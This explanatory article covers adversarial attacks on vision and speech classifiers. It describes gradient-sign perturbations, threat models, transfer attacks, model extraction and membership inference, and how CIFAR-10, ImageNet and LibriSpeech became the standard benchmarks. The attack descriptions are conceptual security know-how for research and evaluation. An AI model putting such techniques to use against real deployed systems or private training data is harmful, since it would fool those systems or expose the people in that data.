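# ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and LibriSpeech as benchmarks for attacks on vision and speech classifiers

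## What is an attack on a classifier, and what does a test dataset supply?

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are public collections of labelled photographs, and LibriSpeech is a public collection of recordings of people reading English aloud, with transcripts. Researchers made them to train and compare programs that recognise images and speech, and they are now also the usual datasets for testing attacks on such programs. In some attacks, the attacker changes an input slightly so that the program gets it wrong. In others, the attacker sends the program many inputs and uses its answers to copy it or to learn about its training data.

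### Classifiers and speech recognisers

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed list of labels. The input is a list of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, for example, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all, which most studies rescale to between 0 and 1. The classifier is a function f that turns an input x of d numbers into C scores, one per label. It outputs the label with the highest score, written argmax f(x).

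The function contains adjustable numbers called weights, and a modern network has millions of them. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to fit a set of labelled examples, the training set. It does this by lowering the loss, a quantity that is large when the classifier gives the right label a poor score. Researchers then measure accuracy on a test set of labelled examples that were not used in training. They keep the two sets separate because a large network can memorise its training examples, and accuracy on memorised examples is a poor guide to accuracy on new ones.

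A speech recogniser also takes in numbers (the height of the sound wave, sampled thousands of times a second), but it outputs a sequence of words, so it is only loosely a "classifier". There is no short list of possible answers, and an answer can be partly right, which is why researchers score recognisers by word error rate, roughly the share of words that are wrong. A typical recogniser still computes scores for letters or pieces of words, and an attacker can manipulate those scores much as they would an image classifier's.

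### Adversarial examples

Let x be an input and y its correct label. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define a successful adversarial perturbation as a list of changes δ that meets two conditions:

argmax f(x + δ) ≠ y, and δ ∈ Δ

Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make, and the altered input x + δ is the adversarial example. Without a limit on Δ, an attacker could satisfy the definition by replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, even though the classifier would be right to change its answer. Researchers try to choose Δ so that y remains the true label of every altered input it allows.

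Most studies do this by capping the size of δ, as measured by a norm, at some number ε, the perturbation budget. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value in the picture by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, so an ℓ2 budget lets the attacker change a few values a lot or many values a little. The ℓ0 norm, which counts how many values change, and the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, are less common.

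A picture of three grey pixels is enough to show an attack working. Suppose there are two labels, cat and dog, and the classifier is linear: it multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means cat and a negative total means dog. (With two labels only the difference between their scores matters, so one number will do.)

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
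| Weight | 2 | −3 | 1 | |
| Original value | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | |
| Weight × original value | 1.0 | −1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 (cat) |
| Change δ | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | |
| Altered value | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Weight × altered value | 0.8 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 (dog) |

The classifier's answer has changed from cat to dog, though no pixel has changed by more than 0.1. The attacker lowered each pixel that has a positive weight and raised the one that has a negative weight, each by the full limit ε: δ = −ε · sign(w). This lowers the total by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, and no other change within the limit lowers it further. Since the total started at 0.4, the attack works for any ε above 0.4/6, or about 0.067. At ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, this attack and every other attack on this picture must fail.

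*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used this arithmetic to explain why tiny changes do so much damage. With n input values and an average absolute weight of m, the total shifts by ε · m · n, so the shift grows with the size of the picture even if the budget per pixel stays the same. If the average absolute weight stays at 2 and the number of values rises from 3 to 3,072, a budget of 8/255 moves the total by about 193. A real classifier's starting total would probably be larger too, so this example only shows how the shift scales. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its pushes mostly cancel. If every weight had size 2, moving each of the 3,072 values up or down by 8/255 at random would typically shift the total by about 3.5.

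Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient (how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel) once, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. With ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 pictures, it raised one network's error rate to 87.15%, and the network gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. On an ImageNet photograph, a change the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image changed the label given by GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time.

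Linearity may not be the main cause. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) mention another possible explanation in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Models may rely on features of a picture that do not match human perception. The method works whatever the cause, but it is weak by current standards. Later attacks take many small gradient steps. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise against using the one-step version as the only test of a defence.

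### What the attacker wants and knows

A claim that a classifier resists attack means little until someone says which attacks. Researchers usually specify them with a threat model, which Carlini and colleagues describe as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For adversarial examples, the capability is mostly the budget, which limits how much the attacker can change the input.

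An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only with a wrong label y* that the attacker picked beforehand. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) writes these goals as C(x_adv) ≠ y and C(x_adv) = y*, where C(x_adv) is the classifier's answer to the altered input and y is the correct label. The goals are the same if the only labels are cat and dog, but they differ when there are many labels. Getting a classifier to mistake one breed of dog for another is presumably much easier than getting it to answer "fire engine". Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so in theory the untargeted attack can't be harder. In practice, Carlini and colleagues note that targeting each wrong label in turn sometimes works better than a single untargeted run, because the two searches optimize different scores.

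The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks also applies to speech, but less clearly. Vassilev and colleagues describe a targeted attack that makes a waveform very similar to an existing one that the recogniser transcribes as any text the attacker chooses. An untargeted attack only has to make the transcript wrong, and since a transcript can be partly or completely wrong, researchers have to decide in each study how much error counts as success.

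An attack depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs. If those include scores, the attacker can estimate a gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring how the scores change. If the model returns only its final label, the attacker has to search along the boundary where the label changes, which takes many more queries. Grey-box attacks fall in between. For example, the attacker may know a network's architecture but not its weights.

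A transfer attack can work without the target model's outputs. The attacker builds adversarial examples on a different model, whose weights they have, and submits them to the target. This often works even when the two models have different architectures and training data.

The white-box setting is useful as a worst case, even though few real attackers have the weights of the system they want to fool. A model that truly withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but the reverse does not follow.

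### Attacks that copy a model or probe its training data

The attacks above try to cause a wrong answer. Another family of attacks collects the model's answers to learn about the model itself or about the people and pictures in its training set. The harm is a loss of secrecy, and the model may still classify everything correctly. The difficulty of these attacks depends on how many queries the attacker needs and what the attacker must know beforehand, since there is no perturbation to keep small.

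Model extraction means copying a model by querying it. An attacker who can see the three-pixel classifier's total can send the pictures (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) and read off all its weights, 2, −3 and 1. Large networks are harder to copy this way, so attackers usually train their own model, the surrogate, on the answers of the model under attack, the victim. Researchers then measure fidelity, the share of inputs on which the surrogate and victim agree, mistakes included. A good surrogate is also useful for building transfer attacks, so extraction is often a step towards fooling the victim.

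Membership inference means deciding whether a given item was in the training set. One of the simplest methods guesses that an item was in the set if the model's loss on it is lower than the model's average loss on training items. This works because training lowers the loss on the items it uses. Revealing membership is harmless for a photograph of a lorry, but if a model was trained on patients with a rare disease, it reveals a patient's diagnosis. Training-data extraction recovers the items themselves, or parts of them.

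### What a shared dataset supplies

Researchers could test an attack on any pictures or recordings, but they would then have to establish several things that a shared dataset supplies.

The most basic thing a test dataset supplies is a set of fixed inputs with agreed labels. An attack on a classifier succeeds when the classifier's answer is wrong, so someone must have settled the right answer in advance. For an image classifier, researchers can then check success by comparing the predicted label with the agreed one. Success is harder to judge for chatbots. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) points out that human raters may disagree about whether a reply is harmful, and that many studies leave the decision to another language model, whose judgments can change with its version.

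A dataset also comes with a known split between training and test data. Attackers who want to fool a model take their inputs from the test data, so that they test the attack on pictures the model has not memorised. For membership inference, the split provides the correct answers. If a model was trained on all the training data and nothing else, the training items are members and the test items are not. A researcher attacking a company's private model usually doesn't have these answers.

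A test dataset can also supply trained models that are free to download. RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues set up for defended image classifiers, offered more than 80 of them at the time of their paper. Before that, researchers commonly tested new ℓ∞ attacks on the same two defended models per dataset, and Croce and colleagues suspected that some attacks had become overfitted to them. Downloading trained models also saves a lot of computing, since a researcher who only wants to test an attack doesn't have to train the target.

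Finally, studies on a shared dataset tend to use the same budgets. RobustBench uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet. A budget is meant to be small enough that a picture's true label survives any change of that size. Some much larger budgets clearly don't meet this condition. Carlini and colleagues note that ℓ∞ noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 pictures unrecognisable, and that at 0.5 an attacker can turn any picture solid grey, so that no classifier can do better than guess. Below that range, the exact figure is largely convention. Studies of speech more often report how quiet the added noise is relative to the recording.

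### Why attacks tested on different data or budgets cannot be ranked

Suppose one paper reports an attack that succeeds on 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures at 8/255, and another reports one that succeeds on 70% of ImageNet pictures at 4/255. These percentages don't show which attack is better, because they also depend on the budget, the picture size and the model. The CIFAR-10 attack had twice the budget, which can only help. The ImageNet attack had larger pictures to work with, which also helps, by the arithmetic above. The models were different, and one may have been easier to fool.

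Budgets under different norms don't convert into each other either. In the three-pixel example, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 was enough to turn the cat into a dog. No attack can do it under an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, because the total started at 0.4 and can fall by at most 0.1 × √14, about 0.37. The customary CIFAR-10 budgets also each allow changes that the other rules out. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255, the ℓ∞ limit, gives an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, which is over the ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Moving a single value by 0.5 stays within the ℓ2 limit but exceeds the ℓ∞ limit almost sixteenfold.

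Even within a single norm and dataset, the order of results often changes with ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, moved ε away from the RobustBench values and found that nearly every defence changed its place in the ranking. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, 17 defences shifted by at least five places. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn of the same problem for attacks, which may do well at one ε and poorly at others.

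Studies also count successes differently. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test pictures correctly before an attack, and the attack makes it misclassify 45 of those 90. The success rate is 50% if the study counts only pictures the model first got right, and 55% if it counts every wrong answer after the attack. Papers use both methods, and Carlini and colleagues mention a third that counts any change of answer, right or wrong.

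Implementations of the same attack can differ widely in strength. Cinà and colleagues compared versions of APGD, a gradient attack, from different code libraries on CIFAR-10. They scored each version by how close it came, across budgets, to the best result from any tested attack. One library's version scored 90.9% and another's 26%. They attributed the difference to details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss.

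Researchers have dealt with this in two ways. *SoK* (2024), a survey of what different attacks assume about the attacker's knowledge, compares published numbers only within the same dataset and, where possible, only on models from the same source. *AttackBench* (2024) reruns 102 attacks on the same data and models with the same limit on computing. Rerunning takes much more work but is more convincing, because published numbers also reflect differences in code and computing.

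The same constraint applies to attacks that copy models. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a framework for comparing them, accepts accuracy and fidelity as common measures only when the test data are the same. It calls a comparison fair only when the attackers also started with the same knowledge. An attacker who already has half the victim's training set has an easier task than one who starts with nothing.

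## What do CIFAR-10, ImageNet and LibriSpeech contain?

All three datasets are made of material that was already on the internet. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet contain photographs found through search engines, and LibriSpeech contains audiobooks recorded by volunteers. Labeling this material was harder than collecting it. Paid students checked the CIFAR-10 pictures one class at a time, tens of thousands of online workers voted on the ImageNet pictures, and the text of each book served as the transcript for LibriSpeech. Researchers score attacks against these labels, so the quality of the labels matters.

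### CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a small part of a collection called 80 Million Tiny Images. *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009) describes how researchers at MIT and New York University built the collection over six months. They entered every non-abstract noun in WordNet, a database of English words, into several image search engines. They kept roughly the first 3,000 results for each noun and shrank every picture to 32 by 32 pixels. They also removed exact duplicates and pictures that were mostly white, which tended not to be photographs. This left about 80 million pictures under 79,000 search terms.

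The search term gave each picture a rough label, which was often wrong. In *ImageNet*, the paper that introduced that dataset, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) estimated that 10 to 25% of the pictures under a typical Tiny Images term were usable. Krizhevsky needed reliable labels to test whether training a network on two million unlabelled tiny images would help it classify pictures afterwards.

He and his colleagues paid students to remove the mislabelled pictures. Each student was given one class, such as "ship", and looked through all the search results for that word. There were only 3,000 results, too few for the 6,000 pictures in each final class, so the students also went through the results for narrower terms, such as "cargo ship", "ocean liner" and "frigate".

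The instruction sheet told students to ask whether they would be quite likely to say the class name if they had to describe the main object with a single basic category. They rejected cartoons, line drawings and pictures with two or more equally prominent objects, even if all the objects belonged to the class. They kept pictures with unusual viewpoints, cluttered backgrounds or partly hidden objects if they could still identify the object. The sheet said that wrongly including a picture was worse than wrongly leaving one out. Krizhevsky paid the students by the hour, so they had no financial reason to rush, and his team then checked every label.

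These rules suit attack studies well. Most CIFAR-10 pictures have one main object and one sensible answer, so if a classifier answers "frog" for an attacked picture of a ship, it is very unlikely that there was a frog in the picture all along. (A few wrong labels got through anyway.)

The ten CIFAR-10 classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. They do not overlap. "Automobile" covers saloon cars and SUVs, "truck" covers only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks. Some classes are much easier to confuse than others. One of Krizhevsky's own classifiers often misclassified cats as dogs but seldom misclassified animals as vehicles, though it occasionally labelled a bird as an airplane.

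Before dividing the pictures into training and test sets, Krizhevsky removed duplicates by measuring the ℓ2 distance between pictures. He set the threshold loosely enough to catch re-saved copies of the same file, though it missed some near-duplicates. He then randomly picked 5,000 pictures from each class for training and left 1,000 for testing, which makes 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures. CIFAR-10 has no separate validation set for choosing between versions of a model. Because the split was random, the training and test pictures should differ only by chance. This is useful for testing membership inference, since an attack can't tell the two groups apart by how they were collected.

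Each picture takes up 3,072 bytes, one for each colour value, and the full download is about 160 megabytes. Krizhevsky's download page, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, includes a request to cite the 2009 report but no licence. The University of Waikato, which hosts a copy, lists the licence as "Unclear". The pictures came from web searches, so the photographers probably own the copyright in many of them.

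### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

In 2020 the creators of Tiny Images permanently took the dataset offline. According to Lero, an Irish software research centre, this was a direct result of work by its researcher Abeba Birhane and by Vinay Prabhu, chief scientist at a privacy start-up. They had found thousands of pictures labelled with racist and misogynistic insults. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reported that nearly 2,000 pictures were labelled with the same racial slur, and that the dataset contained pornographic pictures, some taken without the subject's consent.

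The slurs came from WordNet, because the creators had automatically searched for its nouns, some of which are insults. In their statement, which The Next Web (2020) reprinted, they said they did not try to clean the collection instead because it had too many pictures, and people often can't recognise what a picture shows at 32 by 32 pixels. Even checking by hand could not guarantee that they would remove every offensive picture. According to *Tiny Images, Outsized Biases*, they also wrote that such content alienates people whom the research community is trying to include. They asked other researchers to stop using the collection and to delete their copies.

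CIFAR-10 is still available. It has much less of this problem than its parent because none of its ten classes is a category of people, and because a person looked at every picture and could reject unclear ones, which nobody had done for the other 80 million. (CIFAR-100, which Krizhevsky collected in the same way, does have classes for people, such as "woman" and "boy".) The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *CIFAR-10* entry nevertheless warns that any set of pictures from the web may contain sensitive material by accident.

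A good way to check a CIFAR-10 result is to repeat it on new pictures from the same source, but the withdrawal left that source without an official copy.

### The full ImageNet collection

ImageNet also started from WordNet and web searches, but its creators kept the pictures at full size and had people check them. WordNet groups words with the same meaning into sets called synsets, and arranges the synsets in a hierarchy in which each one is a kind of the one above. Husky, for example, is under working dog, which is under dog, then canine, and so on up to mammal. Deng and colleagues planned to illustrate most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun synsets with 500 to 1,000 pictures each, or about 50 million in total, but ImageNet never came close to that size. It had 3.2 million pictures in 5,247 synsets when they published their paper in 2009, and 14,197,122 in 21,841 synsets by August 2014.

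The ImageNet team found candidate pictures by entering each synset's synonyms into several search engines. Because the engines returned at most about a thousand pictures per query, the team varied the queries. For "whippet" they also tried "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and they translated the terms into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave more than 10,000 candidates per synset on average, but only about 10% could be expected to match the synset.

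The ImageNet team sorted the candidate pictures using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. A worker saw a definition, a link to Wikipedia and a batch of pictures, and marked the ones that contained the object. Several workers voted on each picture, because people make mistakes and some categories are hard. The number of votes depended on the category. The team first had at least ten people vote on a sample of pictures from each category, and used the results to estimate how reliable a given set of votes was. For "cat", two votes in favour and none against meant a 97% chance that the picture was right. For "Burmese cat", the same votes meant only an 83% chance, so the system collected more votes. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, count more than 50,000 workers and 160 million candidate pictures.

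When an independent group checked a sample of ImageNet synsets, 99.7% of the pictures were correctly labelled on average. This is a very good score, but the labelling question was fairly easy. Workers decided whether a picture contained a given object, and the team encouraged them to say yes even if the picture was cluttered or the object was partly hidden. They did not decide whether it was the main object or whether another category would fit better. So a correctly labelled ImageNet picture can also show an object from another category, which CIFAR-10's rules were meant to prevent. A classifier that names the other object is marked wrong, even without an attack.

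ImageNet's use of WordNet caused much the same trouble as it had for Tiny Images. In 2009 the team had removed synsets whose WordNet definitions marked them as offensive, but this missed many. Yang and colleagues, who included two of ImageNet's original creators, went through the 2,832 synsets for kinds of people. They judged 1,593 of them unsafe, either because the term was offensive in itself or because it could offend when applied to a stranger's photograph, as with sexual orientation or religion. These synsets held 600,040 pictures. Of the other 1,239, only 158 described something that a picture can show. (A photograph can't show that someone is a philanthropist.)

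The team disabled downloads of the full collection in January 2019 while it worked on this. In March 2021, it announced that it had removed 2,702 of the person synsets (ImageNet, 2021). These changes hardly affect attack results, because researchers almost never test attacks on the full collection.

### The 1,000-class challenge set

Attack papers that report results on "ImageNet" nearly always use a smaller set made for the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a yearly contest that ran from 2010 to 2017. Its organisers describe it in Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. The version researchers use has had the same 1,000 classes since 2012.

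The organisers chose the classes so that none is a subcategory of another. "Dog" and "husky" could not both be classes, for example, because every picture of a husky would then have two correct labels. For the first contest, they drew synsets at random and removed the obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they replaced 321 of the classes, partly because entrants now had to locate objects within the picture, which makes little sense for a class like "New Zealand beach".

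In 2012 the organizers of the ImageNet challenge replaced 90 classes with dog breeds, to test whether programs could make fine distinctions. The set has had 120 dog breeds since then. They make up 12% of the classes and, because every class has the same number of validation pictures, 12% of the validation set, or 6,000 pictures. An untargeted attack that makes a classifier call a rottweiler a Bernese mountain dog succeeds on ImageNet but would not on CIFAR-10, where both belong to the class "dog". Untargeted success rates on ImageNet therefore include a fair number of mistakes that many people would also make.

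| Part of the challenge set (2012 onwards) | Pictures | Per class | Labels public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,281,167 | 732 to 1,300 | Yes |
| Validation | 50,000 | 50 | Yes |
| Test | 100,000 | 100 | No |

Attack papers use ImageNet's validation set because the organisers never published the test labels. Contestants ran their programs on the test pictures and sent the answers to a server, which scored them. This stopped anyone from tuning a program to the test set, but it also makes the set awkward for attacks, since researchers need the correct labels to run and score an untargeted attack. Many developers have used the validation set to choose between versions of their models, so accuracy on it may be slightly inflated. Studies often attack only a sample of its 50,000 pictures to save computing.

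The training pictures came from the existing ImageNet collection. Russakovsky and colleagues gathered new pictures for the validation and test sets, using the same search and voting method, and split them between the two sets at random. They checked 1,500 test pictures by hand and found five wrong labels, again 99.7% correct, though later researchers who asked harder questions found many more problems. The separate collection could matter for membership inference, because training and validation pictures may differ in small ways unrelated to whether a model was trained on them, and an attack could pick up on those differences.

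The contest's scoring was also more lenient than that of attack studies. A program could give five guesses per picture and was marked correct if one of them matched the label, because a picture might show several objects. By this measure, the winner's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the organisers then retired the classification contest. Attack studies normally count only the top guess, so an attack succeeds if it moves the correct label from first place to second, though the contest would still have marked the classifier correct.

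### How big is an ImageNet picture?

ImageNet pictures vary in size and average around 400 by 350 pixels, but most classifiers take inputs of a fixed size, so researchers usually crop the pictures to 224 by 224 pixels. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) follow the common practice of cropping at a random place during training and always cropping the centre during testing. They also flip some of the training crops left to right. The random crops and flips give the network more varied examples.

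A square of this size has 150,528 colour values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture. In most studies the attacker alters these values rather than the original photograph, so the budget applies to the network's input. A real attacker who uploads an altered photograph to a website has less control, because the site may resize or crop it.

### Faces in the challenge set

Only three of the 1,000 classes are kinds of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), so removing person synsets did not change the challenge set. But people also appear in pictures of other things, sitting on chairs, walking dogs or drinking beer. Yang, Yau and colleagues looked for faces with Amazon's face-detection software and had Mechanical Turk workers correct its mistakes, which included many animal faces labelled as human. They found 562,626 faces in 243,198 pictures, or 17% of all pictures. The share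 was 59% for clothing and under 2% for birds.

They then made versions of the dataset with the faces blurred or covered, and trained and tested a range of networks on each. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. The ImageNet team offers the blurred version as a separate dataset, and the standard version still shows faces. A paper that uses the blurred version should mention it, because about a sixth of the pictures differ from those in other studies.

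Yang and colleagues also point out that it is pointless to stop an attacker from inferring which pictures are in ImageNet, since any researcher can get the whole dataset. The same is true of CIFAR-10 and LibriSpeech. Researchers who run membership inference on models trained with these data are practising for cases in which the training data are private, and the attack reveals nothing new about the people in the pictures.

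ImageNet's terms of use are stricter than CIFAR-10's. ImageNet does not own the copyright in the pictures and provides them only for non-commercial research and education.

### LibriSpeech

LibriSpeech contains about 1,000 hours of people reading books aloud in English. The recordings come from LibriVox, a project in which volunteers make audiobooks of out-of-copyright works. In *Librispeech*, Panayotov, Chen and colleagues (2015) aligned the recordings with the texts of the same books on Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and cut them into short segments, each with its own transcript. This meant they didn't have to pay people to transcribe the audio.

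LibriSpeech was also designed so that no speaker would appear in both the training and the test data, because a recogniser might otherwise score well only because it had been trained on the same voice. Its creators left out types of recording that usually have several readers, such as dramatic readings, and used software to detect changes of speaker in the rest. They checked the doubtful cases themselves and discarded a few recordings with very poor sound. They balanced the number of men and women, and the amount of speech from each.

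Keeping training and test speakers separate is good practice for measuring accuracy but complicates membership inference. An attack that can tell training recordings from test recordings may only have learned to tell which speakers were in the training set.

The audio has 16,000 samples per second, so about nine and a half seconds of speech contain as many numbers as a cropped ImageNet picture. Each sample has 16 bits, or 65,536 possible levels, compared with 256 for a colour value in an ordinary picture. This is one reason a budget such as 8/255 has no natural counterpart in speech.

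LibriSpeech has the clearest licence of the three datasets. Its official download page, OpenSLR's *LibriSpeech ASR corpus*, lists the licence as CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone use and adapt the data, even commercially, if they credit the source. The training data total about 59 gigabytes in three files, but the main test sets are only about 350 megabytes each, so attacking an existing recogniser does not require a large download.

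### How LibriSpeech separates "clean" from "other" speech

LibriSpeech has two test sets, "test-clean" and "test-other", and the names are a bit misleading. Nobody listened to the recordings to judge how clean they were. Panayotov and colleagues used an automatic procedure:

1. They trained a recogniser on part of the Wall Street Journal corpus, an older collection of people reading newspaper text aloud.
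2. They used it to transcribe the LibriVox recordings. To help it, they gave it statistics on which words tend to follow which in the book being read.
3. They compared its transcripts with the text of the books and worked out a word error rate for each speaker: the number of wrong, missing and extra words, divided by the number of words in the correct text.
4. They ranked the speakers by this rate and split the list roughly in the middle. The half with fewer errors became "clean" and the half with more errors became "other".

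A "clean" speaker is someone whose speech was transcribed relatively accurately by a particular recogniser trained on newspaper readings. Panayotov and colleagues meant the procedure to favour better recordings and accents closer to US English, and on average it probably did. But it can't separate recording quality from accent, so someone with an excellent microphone and a strong Scottish accent might well end up in "other". Step 2 should at least have reduced the effect of unusual vocabulary, since it gave the recogniser statistics from the same book.

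"Clean" recordings can also contain background noise. When a study reports how quiet an attacker's noise is, it counts any hiss already in the recording as part of the original.

For test-clean, Panayotov and colleagues picked 20 men and 20 women at random from the clean half and used about eight minutes of speech from each, roughly 5 hours and 20 minutes in total. They made a development set (the speech researchers' term for a validation set) of the same size in the same way. The remaining clean speakers went into two training sets of about 100 and 360 hours, with at most 25 minutes per speaker so that no voice would dominate. A result on all of test-clean is based on thousands of sentences but only 40 voices, which is a small sample if attacks work better on some voices than on others.

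The "other" half supplied a training set of about 500 hours and its own development and test sets. Panayotov and colleagues wanted harder speech for the test set, so they ranked the speakers in this half from easiest to hardest and drew at random from the third quarter of the list. Test-other is more difficult than test-clean, but it leaves out the hardest quarter of speakers, whom the recogniser handled worst.

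### The three datasets side by side

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet challenge set | LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Web image searches, through Tiny Images | Web image searches | LibriVox audiobooks |
| Origin of the labels | Paid students, with every label checked again | Votes by Mechanical Turk workers | Book texts from Project Gutenberg |
| Possible answers | 10 classes | 1,000 classes, including 120 dog breeds | Any sequence of words |
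| Size of one item | 32×32 pixels (3,072 values) | Varies, usually cropped to 224×224 pixels (150,528 values) | Varies, 16,000 values per second |
| Training data | 50,000 pictures | 1,281,167 pictures | About 960 hours |
| Validation or development data | None | 50,000 pictures | One "clean" and one "other" set |
| Test data | 10,000 pictures | 100,000 pictures with secret labels | One "clean" and one "other" set |
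| How the test data differ from the training data | Random split of the same pictures | Separately collected pictures | Different speakers |
| Licence | None stated | Non-commercial research and education only | CC BY 4.0 |
| Withdrawals and changes | Parent collection withdrawn in 2020 | Classes unchanged since 2012; separate face-blurred version | |

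## Why do researchers test attacks on these three datasets?

CIFAR-10, ImageNet and LibriSpeech were created for other purposes, but the first researchers to attack deep networks used data on which others had already trained well-known models. Public contests then set rules for attacking some of these datasets, and most later researchers followed those rules, partly for good reasons and partly because others did.

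### How CIFAR-10 and ImageNet became customary

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave adversarial examples their name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They attacked networks that classified MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of handwritten digits; AlexNet, the best-known ImageNet classifier of the time; and a network with about a billion weights trained on YouTube images. They did not use CIFAR-10. For a picture x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that made the network output l while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. This problem is too hard to solve exactly, so they instead minimised c·|r| + loss(x + r, l) and searched for a suitable c. They found an adversarial example for every picture they tried. Over 64 AlexNet pictures, the average change was about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, or less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image.

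Goodfellow and colleagues added CIFAR-10 a year later but still used MNIST for their adversarial training. A survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), named MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as the three most widely used datasets for testing attacks on image classifiers. It recommended ImageNet on the grounds that MNIST and CIFAR-10 were small and simple, and so easy both to attack and to defend.

MNIST turned out to be much easier to defend than CIFAR-10. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained networks on images that a multi-step gradient attack had altered during training. Their best MNIST network kept more than 89% accuracy under their strongest attacks, while their CIFAR-10 network kept only 46%, which left other researchers much to improve.

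Mądry and colleagues also invited others to attack both networks. *cifar10 challenge* (2017) required entrants to submit altered copies of all 10,000 test images, with no pixel value changed by more than 8 on the 0–255 scale. The organisers published their training code but kept the network's weights secret, so entrants had to build attacks on other models that might transfer to this one. The leaderboard for this round lists only the organisers' own entries, the best of which reduced accuracy to 63.39%. In the earlier *mnist challenge* (2017), the best transfer attack left accuracy at 92.76%. In December 2017 the organisers released the CIFAR-10 weights and started a white-box leaderboard, where outside entries had lowered accuracy from 47.04% to 44.71% by the following August. RobustBench, the public leaderboard for defended classifiers, later used the same CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, and the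 challenge probably did a lot to make that limit customary.

ImageNet had its own contest in the same year. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, describe how Google Brain organised it for the NeurIPS conference. They wanted a problem that was hard enough to be interesting, and familiar enough that entrants could reuse existing classifiers instead of building their own. They also wanted pictures that nobody had used before, so that entrants couldn't tune their programs to them. ImageNet met the first two requirements. To meet the third, the organisers collected new pictures that fitted ImageNet's classes, labelled them with an existing ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. They gave entrants 1,000 of these pictures for development and kept 5,000 secret for the final. (Labelling with a classifier may have favoured pictures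 that classifiers find easy.)

Entrants submitted 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences to the final round, and the organisers ran the attacks against the defences at budgets from 4/255 to 16/255. The winning defence classified 95.3% of the attacked pictures correctly on average, but only 11.8% against the attack that fooled it most often. The highest worst-case score was 53.6%, from a defence that came 24th. The contest ranked entrants by their average score, but the worst case is more useful for security because a real attacker could choose the attack that works.

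A second contest, *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), used Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 ImageNet pictures in 200 classes, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. (Tiny ImageNet is unrelated to the withdrawn Tiny Images collection.) These organisers also collected new test pictures and kept them secret.

Croce and colleagues point out that such contests have a deadline, so they capture only the best defences at that time. RobustBench has no deadline, and it started with leaderboards for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes. But it scores models on the datasets' public images, so it lacks the protection against tuning that the contests got from secret ones.

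### How speech researchers came to LibriSpeech

The first attacks on speech recognisers used different datasets. *Houdini* (2017), an attack on models with complicated outputs such as transcripts, already cites LibriSpeech. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) attacked Mozilla's DeepSpeech recogniser using clips from Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteers' recordings. Other early studies used Speech Commands, a Google collection of one-second recordings of single words. Single words have a short list of possible answers, so scoring is as simple as for pictures, but the results can't show whether an attacker can control a whole sentence.

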